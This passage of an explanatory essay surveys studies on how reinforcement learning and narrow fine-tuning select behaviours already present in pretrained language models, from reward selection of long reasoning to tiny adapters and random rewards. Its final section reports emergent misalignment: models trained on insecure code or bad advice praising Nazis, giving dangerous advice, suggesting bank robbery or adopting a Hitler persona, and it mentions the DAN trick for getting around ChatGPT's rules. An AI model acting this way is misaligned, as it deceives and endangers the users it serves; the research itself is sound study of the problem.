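| After round 1 | 0.40 | 2 to 3 | 50 tokens |
| After round 2 | 0.57 | 4 to 3 | 50 tokens |
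| After round 3 | 0.73 | 8 to 3 | 50 tokens |

The first round changes the model very little. Raising the longer mode's weight from 0.25 to 0.40, without altering the text within either mode, takes a KL divergence of about 0.08 bits per response. The average length of sampled responses rises from about 13 tokens to 21. But the greedy response becomes fifty times longer, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. Someone who looked only at greedy responses would think the model had gained a new ability, although it could already do the task in a quarter of its samples.

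The doubling continues because training on correct guesses doesn't teach the network to compute parity in one step, so the short mode's accuracy stays at 50% in every round.

Tsilivis and colleagues saw this pattern in experiments that started from p = 0.25 and used GRPO, REINFORCE or STaR, a method that repeatedly samples responses, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them. Greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very few training texts, while responses grew from 1 token to 50. Rewarding only the final answer usually worked as well as checking every step, but STaR became unstable when sampling was unusually random, because it trained on lucky guesses.

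### How many rounds it takes

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simpler model, a chain of linear predictors with one for each position in the output. After pretraining with p below one third, the number of STaR rounds before greedy decoding always gives the full, correct working grows only in proportion to

log((1 − p)/p).

Each round doubles the odds of the long mode, and greedy decoding switches to it once those odds pass 1 to 2. Without errors, the number of rounds needed is therefore the first whole number above log₂((1 − p)/2p), where p is the long mode's starting probability. That is one round for p = 0.25, six for p = 0.01 and nineteen for p = 0.000001.

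The theorem requires a reward that checks the whole response, so a long answer with a mistake in the middle earns nothing. Pretraining must also bring the probabilities of the modes close to their true values, with an error that is small compared with p/(1 − p), because errors can double from round to round along with the odds. Finally, each round needs enough training steps to learn from the long texts, which takes more steps when they are rarer. If p shrinks no faster than some fixed power of the length of the list, the total number of steps also grows only as a power of that length, but this guarantee fails if p shrinks exponentially.

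The guaranteed number of steps is far larger than the experiments needed. The proof also restarts the linear model from zero before every round, so only a set of texts carries over from the previous round. Real training continues from the existing weights, which should be faster.

Reward also failed when the model hadn't yet learned to answer correctly in the long mode. If Tsilivis and colleagues stopped pretraining too early, reinforcement learning could make responses longer without making them right. With the share of long texts held at only 5%, reinforcement learning was unreliable after 20,000 pretraining steps and succeeded more often after 50,000. The longer pretraining had given the model more practice at the intermediate steps of the solution.

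A third, medium-length kind of text made this clearer. It skipped every other running product, so it was shorter than the full working but harder to learn. Tsilivis and colleagues then penalized length, so the best strategy was the shortest mode that worked. A model pretrained for 50,000 steps became both accurate and brief. After only 5,000 steps of pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned the medium-length texts, the same penalty made training fail.

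But training with reward sometimes worked even when accuracy beforehand was low. In another test, each step of the training texts had a 10% chance of being wrong, and errors carried forward through the running products. Sampled accuracy after pretraining was close to chance, but some combinations of algorithm and sampling settings still produced models that solved the task. Tsilivis and colleagues don't explain this result.

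### The key and the hammer

At p = 0.25, successful long responses turn up in any batch of reasonable size. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the useful behavior is much rarer. They trained models with 10.7 million parameters on 9 million text games in which a player must get past obstacles to leave a room. A locked chest, for example, comes with a key and a hammer. The key normally opens it but fails at random one time in five. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure gives the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell a random failure from a changed lock.

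The games test nine rules like this, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, and include another thirty rules as filler. The alternative tool is always the usual tool for some other obstacle, so a hammer, for example, is not unusual in itself.

After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ),

which is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one try remains, the hammer succeeds when the lock has changed, and the key succeeds 80% of the time when it hasn't. The hammer is therefore the better choice once the probability of a changed lock passes 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. An ideal player would try the key twice and then switch.

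The scripted player whose games made up the training text followed a different policy. It calculated the same probabilities but used each one as its chance of switching, so after two failures it picked up the hammer 57% of the time. The base models matched this policy closely, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. The probability of choosing the hammer fell to 10% after one failure but rose to 77% after two, even though the key earns most of the rewards in the game as a whole. The reweighting rule predicts both changes. With one try left after a single failure, the key succeeds about 63% of the time and the hammer 21%. After two failures, the key succeeds about 35% of the time and the hammer 57%.

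To make the switch rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a second player that kept using the key until it had failed four times, which is too late to win. They prepared seven mixtures, in which switches made up between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 of the decisions after two failures. They trained ten base models on each mixture and ran GRPO on each model three times, with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts. This gave 210 runs of up to 102,400 attempts each.

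The results were close to all or nothing. In 138 runs the model learned to switch for none of the nine rules, in 53 it learned all nine, and only 19 runs fell in between. A rule counted as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than five percentage points, beyond measurement noise. At the most common level, 21 of 30 runs learned more than half the rules. At 1 in 232 or below, none of the 90 runs did.

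In those 90 runs, training made the switch even less likely, cutting the base model's small probability of using the hammer by a quarter to a half. Attempts with the key kept earning rewards, and too few attempts with the hammer succeeded to offset them. A run can therefore move away from the better action even though the reweighting rule favors it, because the rule describes average behavior and each run learns only from the attempts it samples.

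When a run did learn to switch tools, the change extended well beyond the rewarded actions. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules during training, but its probability of switching tools on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. Training had strengthened a broader mode, a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. Someone who counted only the attempts on that rule would have found none to reward and predicted no change.

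### Counting the groups that succeed

Why did some runs take off while others with the same settings didn't? Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a number they could calculate before training predicted the odds. Let q be the probability that the base model, in one attempt at a given problem, switches at the right time and wins. A group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability

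1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

Summing this over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, the chance of taking off was 10% when this number was about 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was about 80.

The number of successful groups matters more than the number of successful attempts because a second success in the same group adds little. Suppose the lock has changed in 5% of problems and the base model finds the winning switch in one of every fifty attempts at those. With groups of 4, the budget covers 25,600 problems. About 1,280 of them have a changed lock, and about 99 of those groups contain a success. With groups of 256, the budget covers only 400 problems. About 20 have a changed lock, and nearly all of those groups contain a success. Both runs would produce about 102 winning switches, but by the fitted curve the first would almost certainly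 take off and the second probably wouldn't. In the real experiment, at the most common level of switching, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, and 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

Repeating problems also helped, since each repeat creates a new group. When the runs with groups of 256 repeated the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten began improving rapidly. In tests with groups of 4, training on fewer problems more often worked better than the count predicted, because the chance of success on a problem grows as the model practices it.

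When the starting odds were 1 in 232, none of 30 runs took off with the standard budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as many attempts. The fitted curve gives 15.1, though this match is weaker evidence than it looks because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues included these runs when they fitted the curve. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve suggests that a 50% chance of taking off would require about 40 times the standard budget. Which modes reward can select therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as the base model.

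One long training run worked better than splitting the same budget into eight short runs from the same starting point. Successes rose sharply during the single run for 9 of 10 base models, but only 3 of 10 had such a rise in any of their short runs. Each restart discarded the small gains that would have made the next success more likely.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated seven of these tests under twelve changes to the training method and model size. The number of successful groups was still a better predictor than the number of attempts or distinct problems in every case, but the number of successful groups needed varied. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer doubled or tripled it, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. Models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters needed about the same number. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and this method, and the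 fitted formula did not predict results for settings outside the range it covered.

### From a few modes to many

These experiments show that selection alone can produce sudden, large improvements. They can't show that the same thing happens in a large model, because the researchers put the useful mode into the training text themselves. Tsilivis and colleagues assume that web text contains correct, detailed solutions even to very hard problems, if only rarely. Their theorem doesn't cover problems for which the text contains no such solution.

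Their tests on multiplication show how much depends on this assumption. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems, some of which included the full working. When a quarter of the five-digit examples included working, greedy accuracy stayed near zero during pretraining and rose rapidly with reward. A guess at a ten-digit product is almost never right, so a single round of filtering would remove nearly all the guesses. But with seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, the models never learned the long method, so reward could not select it.

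Real text also contains far more than two modes, and their success rates can change during training. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary conditions by pretraining models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included solved problems in up to three recognizable formats: short programs from TinyGSM, code in a different style from OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary prose from OpenMathInstruct2. After reinforcement learning on grade-school problems, with correct answers rewarded, the model nearly always settled on one format, often within a single pass through the problems. With a KL penalty ten times stronger, some answers remained in a second format that was about as accurate, consistent with the reward-tilted distribution.

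The models usually settled on the format that was most accurate at the start, even when another was more common. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's almost exclusively. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate. But this time the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its overall accuracy fell.

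The larger model also didn't follow the simple rule. Prose was its least common format at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM's programs, but it became the dominant format, and the model ended up more accurate than the small one trained on the same text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to solve problems in prose. The reweighting rule assumes fixed success rates, so it can predict the wrong dominant format when one format improves faster than another. Reward can also improve answers within a format, since a small model that had seen only TinyGSM's programs still became more accurate.

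The all-or-nothing pattern may also be less common in large models. All 39 rules in the key-and-hammer games have the same structure, so a success on any of them could strengthen one shared habit. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues offer this explanation but did not look inside the networks to check it. A model trained on the web has many habits that overlap only partly, so some could become common while others stay rare.

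Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to move their test to OLMo-3-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. On single decisions, its final version was less willing to switch away from the usual tool after one failure when it had a stronger prior link between that tool and the obstacle. But it won only 60% of complete games even when the lock had not changed, mostly because it gave invalid commands. That was too unreliable for reinforcement learning, so they could not test whether the count of successful groups predicts take-off in a model with ordinary pretraining.

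## How small the signal or the update can be

To test whether later training mostly selects among modes a model already learned from web text, researchers can shrink the training signal or the update and see when the change in behavior disappears. If training mostly selects, large changes should persist even after severe cuts, especially in models whose pretraining included plenty of the relevant text.

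### The thinnest ordinary adapters

Thinking Machines compared rank-1 LoRA adapters, the smallest kind, with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, in reinforcement learning on math problems. They trained Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a harder set from school competitions, rewarding only correct answers. They tried a range of learning rates (the size of each update step) for every setup. At its best learning rate, the rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning to within the noise of the runs.

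They chose Llama because Alibaba had pretrained its popular Qwen models on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. But a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, on a bigger and harder set of problems called DeepMath, gave the same result. The learning curves for adapters of different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical, and so were the scores on two recent AIME competitions. In both kinds of run the model began to backtrack and check its work, and its reasoning grew longer. (Responses could not exceed 8,192 tokens, so the comparison doesn't cover very long reasoning.)

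Low-rank adapters did fall behind full fine-tuning when the training signal was richer. In supervised fine-tuning on large sets of written responses, they kept up at first and then slowed, sooner at lower ranks, which suggests they had run out of capacity. In reinforcement learning, they had more than enough. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B contains about 3 million numbers, each able to store roughly two bits, while the grades in the MATH run carried at most 320,000 bits. *Tina*, which used low-rank adapters for reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, also reports large gains in reasoning at low cost. Researchers had to test updates much smaller than a rank-1 adapter to find where small updates fail.

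### Thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues did this with a method they call TinyLoRA. It builds a change to a weight matrix W in four steps:

1. Split W into simple patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, and keep the two strongest. This is a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, and involves no training.
2. Describe the change as a remixing of those two patterns. A 2 × 2 table R is enough to say how much of each input direction should go to each output direction.
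3. Instead of training R directly, draw a few random 2 × 2 tables P₁, P₂ and so on, freeze them, and train only the amount of each to add.
4. Use the same amounts for many matrices at once.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V hold the output directions, strengths and input directions from the first step. Training changes only the numbers v. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in these experiments, has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, or 196 in all, so 13 numbers amount to one for every fifteen matrices. At 16 bits each they take up 26 bytes.

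Morris and colleagues trained these 13 numbers with GRPO on GSM8K, rewarding answers that exactly matched the correct one, and report that accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Training just one number with reinforcement learning added about four points. The 13 numbers total 208 bits, which is too few to hold the answers to thousands of problems or a course in arithmetic, so nearly all of the final model's ability must have come from the base weights.

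The same paper also has a table of results on several tests, which lists the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2% instead of 76%. From there, 91% is a gain of about three points, and the supervised result of 83% is a loss. The 76% figure could be a mix-up, since it is the table's starting score for a smaller model with three billion parameters. But the smaller model's scores show a similar gap. In a separate test, Morris and colleagues describe it rising more than ten points to 70%, so it must have started below 60%, well under the table's 76%. It seems more likely that the two sets of scores came from different prompts or different ways of extracting the answer. In that case, as many as 12 of the 15 points could come from learning to put the answer where the checker can extract it.

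Format may not explain everything, since the 7B model reached 95% with 120 trained numbers, which is above either starting score. Scores on harder tests also rose in another set of runs, on the hardest MATH problems. With 13 numbers, the average over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. With 196 numbers, it rose to 53.2%, or 87% of that gain. But the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models came from an earlier paper, so differences in evaluation could affect this comparison too.

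Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and training changes only its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. They didn't test this directly, but two of their findings fit it. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning. With 16 trained numbers, the 3B model achieved only 29% of its possible gain on the six tests, less than half the share that the 7B model achieved with 13. Larger models may have more reliable modes to select, although each shared number also changes more weights in a larger model.

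Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. A 1-kilobyte update took Llama to 85% on GSM8K. That the two families needed such different amounts of training suggests that the 26 bytes don't contain the skill itself. Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems, but the families also differ in architecture.

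### One problem, two million attempts

Other experiments allow every weight to change but restrict the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave the same score.

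Another problem, which wasn't hard, worked nearly as well. It gives the wind pressure on a sail and asks for the wind speed, which is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. The untrained model usually got everything right up to the last step, and 58% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70. The dataset's answer was 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong number. After training, the model still scored 72.8% on MATH500.

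Training on one problem can still involve a lot of feedback. Each step used 1,024 attempts at the problem, so a run of 2,000 steps produced about two million graded attempts. Within 100 steps the model almost always gave the rewarded answer, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to a bonus for varied output, which caused occasional mistakes, so some groups of attempts still contained both right and wrong answers. Late in training, the model's answers to the sail problem mixed the correct working with gibberish in several languages, while its answers to test problems stayed readable.

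Most of the improvement came from the model giving an answer at all. Before training, only 60% of its responses put an answer in the required box, and about 40% ended in repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer the checker could read, right or wrong, training on the sail problem raised the MATH500 score by 29 points to 65.4%. Rewarding the listed answer raised it by 37 points. The rest of the improvement seems to depend on the kind of reasoning the problem requires. When they reduced the problem to "calculate the cube root of 2,048", the only step the model often got wrong, training on it did no better than rewarding any readable answer.

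They also changed which answer to the sail problem earned the reward:

| Rewarded answer | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| 12.8 (the dataset's answer) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (the more accurate answer) | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |
| 929,725 (the model doesn't give it) | 64.4% |
| None, with only the bonus for variety and two standard penalties | 65.4% |

With 929,725 as the target, no attempt succeeds and the advantages are all zero, so the change comes from the bonus for variety, as in the last row. A wrong target that the model can reach is worse than one it can't, because training can reinforce the reasoning that leads to it. Correctness therefore matters, but the untrained model scores 36.0%, so it matters less than the first and last rows alone might suggest.

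A prompt could produce much of the same effect without training. When Wang and colleagues began the prompt with the sail problem and a solution generated by the model, the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the problem took it to 79.2%. Models with less untapped ability gained less from this training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 40.8% to 45.8%, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, went from 73.4% to 74.6%. The Instruct model's starting score was almost exactly what its base model reached after training on the one problem.

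Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official releases or standardized evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested. This undermines the claim that such training improves reasoning, but it supports the idea that training selects among abilities the model already has, because an ability that appears with a better prompt was there before training.

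Training on a single mathematics problem can also improve a model's performance in other subjects. Training on the geometry problem raised the 1.5B model's score on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked even better.

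### Rewards that contain no information

Training can improve a model even when the reward has nothing to do with its answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding incorrect answers by 24.1, and rewarding only the format by 13.8.

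Shao and colleagues found that the cap GRPO places on each update might keep the effects of random rewards from canceling exactly. With random rewards, a good rollout is as likely as a bad one to get a positive advantage, so without the cap the pushes on any token would cancel on average. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, but still allows pushes in the opposite direction.

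*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move freely between limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Only downward pushes count above 0.6, and only upward ones count below 0.4, so the two limits balance. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies, while the lower one keeps pushing the token's probability back up. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

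By this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already does most. In Qwen2.5-Math models, that includes reasoning by writing code without running it. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90% after training with uninformative rewards. Strengthening a habit raises accuracy only if the habit already worked better than the alternatives. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

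Wu and colleagues proposed instead that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right final answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection that could not have been in Qwen's training data, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero. Random rewards might therefore be strengthening the recall of memorized solutions.

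To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They conclude that contamination, not strength in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500.

The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized problems. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that memorization caused the gains, because the new problems differed from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They required long decimal calculations, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses. Tokens in the 10-step calculations also typically had probabilities near 0.5, where the cap has almost no effect according to Wu and colleagues' analysis. Random rewards could therefore have failed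 on the arithmetic problems even if Qwen had never seen any MATH-500 problems.

A year later, Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on newly generated word problems, which contamination can't fully explain. They compared two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of main pretraining and one from after five billion more tokens of higher-quality text. In each of 16 runs, both checkpoints trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. On rollouts generated by the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and never ended above 9.5%, while the later one gained 4.5 points on average, from a start of 13.5%, and reached 80.0% in its best run.

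This result is evidence against the idea that stronger models benefit only because fewer of their rollouts are wrong answers that can be rewarded by chance. The models learned from identical rollouts and rewards, so the difference came from the models themselves. But the average gain was small, and the 80.0% figure comes from the best of 16 runs, chosen by test score. Choosing that run used information about correctness that the rewards did not contain.

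Mao and colleagues then replaced each question with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the best of 32 runs with random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Apparently, a prompt that only announces a math problem can put a model into its mode for doing mathematics, and random updates can then occasionally strengthen that mode.

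Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the explanation based on GRPO's cap and argues that capped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the output is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, treats the cap, contamination and the strength of the model as competing explanations and doesn't choose between them, because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. It notes that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. All three explanations rely heavily on the model's existing tendencies, but if contamination explains the gains, the mode being selected is recall of memorized answers, which is much less interesting than reasoning well.

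### The shortest program that does the job

The idea that post-training mostly brings out what a model already has predates these experiments. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model, LIMA, on 1,000 examples and found that it followed instructions well. They proposed what became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", while later training teaches it which formats to use with people. Supporters pointed to how few examples, trained parameters or words of instruction a model needs. Critics replied that accuracy on many tasks keeps rising with much more training, and that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format".

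Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length. The complexity of a task at a given score is the length of the shortest program that achieves the score. If the program can also use a pretrained model θ, the complexity becomes

C(task at score δ | θ) = the shortest length of any program P that scores at least δ with access to θ.

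The hypothesis is that, for many tasks, a program that would be very long without the model is short with access to it. The length includes everything in the program, such as code, data and adapter weights, except the model's own weights and standard software libraries.

No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured their lengths. Some programs put examples in the prompt, some fine-tune the model on a few examples each time they run, and others contain an already trained adapter. The researchers compressed the stored text with the model's predictions, so text that the model already expects takes fewer bits to store.

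On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised OLMo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A similarly short program raised OLMo3-7B's score for translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Zhu and colleagues found similar lengths by a quite different method, compressing the results of reinforcement learning. As with the other experiments, some of the gain on GSM8K may come from showing a base model what form of answer to give.

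Short programs depend on pretraining because they select among behaviors the model has already learned. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to OLMo3-7B with random weights, the best GSM8K score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model.

The last few points can take far more information than the first fifty. Raising OLMo3-32B from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of an ordinary image file and 275 times as long as the program that reached 72.2%. Much longer programs barely improved on 78.4%. We would expect this pattern if a short program can select a way of working but can't supply every fact or correct every weak step. Each remaining kind of error may need its own correction.

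Some of the largest figures reflect how the programs store a change more than how much information the change contains. SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits each. But the training data took up only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training could in principle rebuild those weights while being well under a hundredth as long.

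Post-training greatly shortened the programs. For the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and OLMo3-7B, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, although their post-training had included the training data for these tests. A program for the base model must supply information that the developers had already put into the post-trained model's weights.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the critics by letting the required program length depend on the required score. Their definition also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because it sets no limit on how long a "short" program can be or how good a "high" score must be. The result is a curve of score against length, which is more informative than a verdict on whether post-training is superficial.

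### What each count leaves out

The experiments are small in different respects, and a run that is tiny by one count can be large by another:

| | Numbers that training could change | Different problems | Graded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter on MATH | 3 million | about 10,000 | about 320,000 |
| TinyLoRA on GSM8K | 13 | 7,500 | 90,000 |
| One geometry problem | about 1.5 billion | 1 | about 2 million |

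The number of trained parameters limits how much the final update can store. The number of problems limits the variety of situations in which the model gets feedback, and the number of graded attempts limits how much information the reward can provide. Program length measures how briefly one could describe the finished change to someone who already has the model. None of these measures converts directly into another. TinyLoRA's run provided up to 90,000 bits of reward but produced a 208-bit update. A program describing that update would be longer than 208 bits, which is only 26 characters of code, too few to describe how to build the adapter.

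Each count is also only an upper bound on what the change required. Many settings of the 13 numbers may produce nearly the same behavior, so fewer bits could be enough. A different single problem might have worked in fewer steps. Most of the two million grades for the geometry problem conveyed very little information, because the model was almost certain to succeed by the time they were given. A shorter program than the best one known may always exist.

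The counts also leave out the search that produced the result. Wang and colleagues ranked their problems by first training on all 1,209 of them for 500 steps. They saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the tests. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates and reported the best one for each size of update. Such choices add few bits: about 10 at most for the problem, 7 for the saved version and 3 for the learning rate. (Many other problems worked almost as well, so the first of these choices mattered less than it might seem.)

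Training TinyLoRA's 26-byte update still took a lot of computation. Each run used 90,000 graded solutions, so trying seven learning rates with three random seeds each would have taken nearly 1.9 million.

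## Narrow training and short instructions that change persona and conduct

The mathematics experiments mostly changed how models worked through problems, but narrow training can also change the character a model presents, even on subjects the training never touched. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment.

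Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on the same insecure code. They asked each model eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better conduct. GPT-4.1's average fell from 93.3 to 41.9, and GPT-4o's fell from 93.2 to 67.7. When trained on secure code instead, both scored slightly higher than they had originally. Two Qwen models lost 5 and 11 points after training on secure code, and more than 30 each after training on insecure code.

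### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. These models behaved normally on the standard test questions. Since the answers were the same, the insecure code alone can't have caused the change, and it also mattered whether users had asked for it.

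This control is less clean than it first looked. When Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the test questions in a teacher's request like those in the training data, GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. A version trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping. (GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.)

The effect also occurs when the training data contains no code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI, then trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each subject had 6,000 questions, and every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly.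 Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Bad examples must do more than undo a model's safety training and expose the behavior underneath, because they also affect a model without that training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before the bad examples, it behaved badly in a few narrow areas but not in general. Afterwards, it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained model became.

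The OpenAI team also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using rewards instead of examples, with a grader that favored inaccurate answers in a single subject. Misalignment appeared in many of these runs too. The grader's score contained no text, so it couldn't carry over details from a misbehaving model the way a written example could. Wang and colleagues conclude that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The model's written reasoning sometimes included explicit references to a persona, such as a "bad boy" or DAN, a character from a well-known trick for getting around ChatGPT's rules.

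With rewards, the starting model made a difference. A version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version, although the two versions of GPT-4o had responded about equally to written examples. This is what the earlier experiments on starting odds would predict, because only a written example can supply behavior that the model's own attempts lack. (The reward runs also became less coherent as they went on, so the team tested the latest version of each model that stayed below a limit on incoherent answers.)

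### How few examples it takes

Training on 90 short answers can lead a model to adopt a particular persona. In a dataset that Dubiński and colleagues describe, each of these answers fits Adolf Hitler's biography. One, for example, names Wagner as a favorite composer. The 90 questions all ask for the same unusual answer format, and the dataset also includes 3,000 ordinary examples. After seven passes through this data, GPT-4.1 behaved normally until a question asked for the unusual format. It then said its name was Hitler in 31% of replies and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard test questions.

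An answer such as liking Wagner doesn't identify anyone on its own, but the 90 answers together narrow down who the person is. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits, so each answer needs to supply less than a quarter of a bit on average. The model had already learned the person's name and politics in pretraining.

Examples in a prompt can change a model's behavior broadly without changing its weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in a prompt lead to misaligned answers on unrelated questions when the prompt presents them as behavior to continue. Presenting the same answers as evidence to consult has much less effect. Some models are not susceptible at all, but for those that are, the effect of framing is good evidence that the prompt selects among modes the model already has.

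The number of examples is only a rough guide to the strength of the signal. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that some harmful examples cause far more misalignment than others, and that the most influential ones differ from model to model. A small set of well-chosen examples might therefore cause as much misalignment as thousands of others, though a set chosen for one model might have little effect on another.

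Reversing the change can also look easier than it is. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to work almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. Similar artifacts may explain some of the speed in other experiments.

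### Which character would write this?

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues explains these results as an inference from each training example about what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training makes the Assistant, the character whose lines the model writes in a conversation, more like that character. For example, someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than average to wish them harm.

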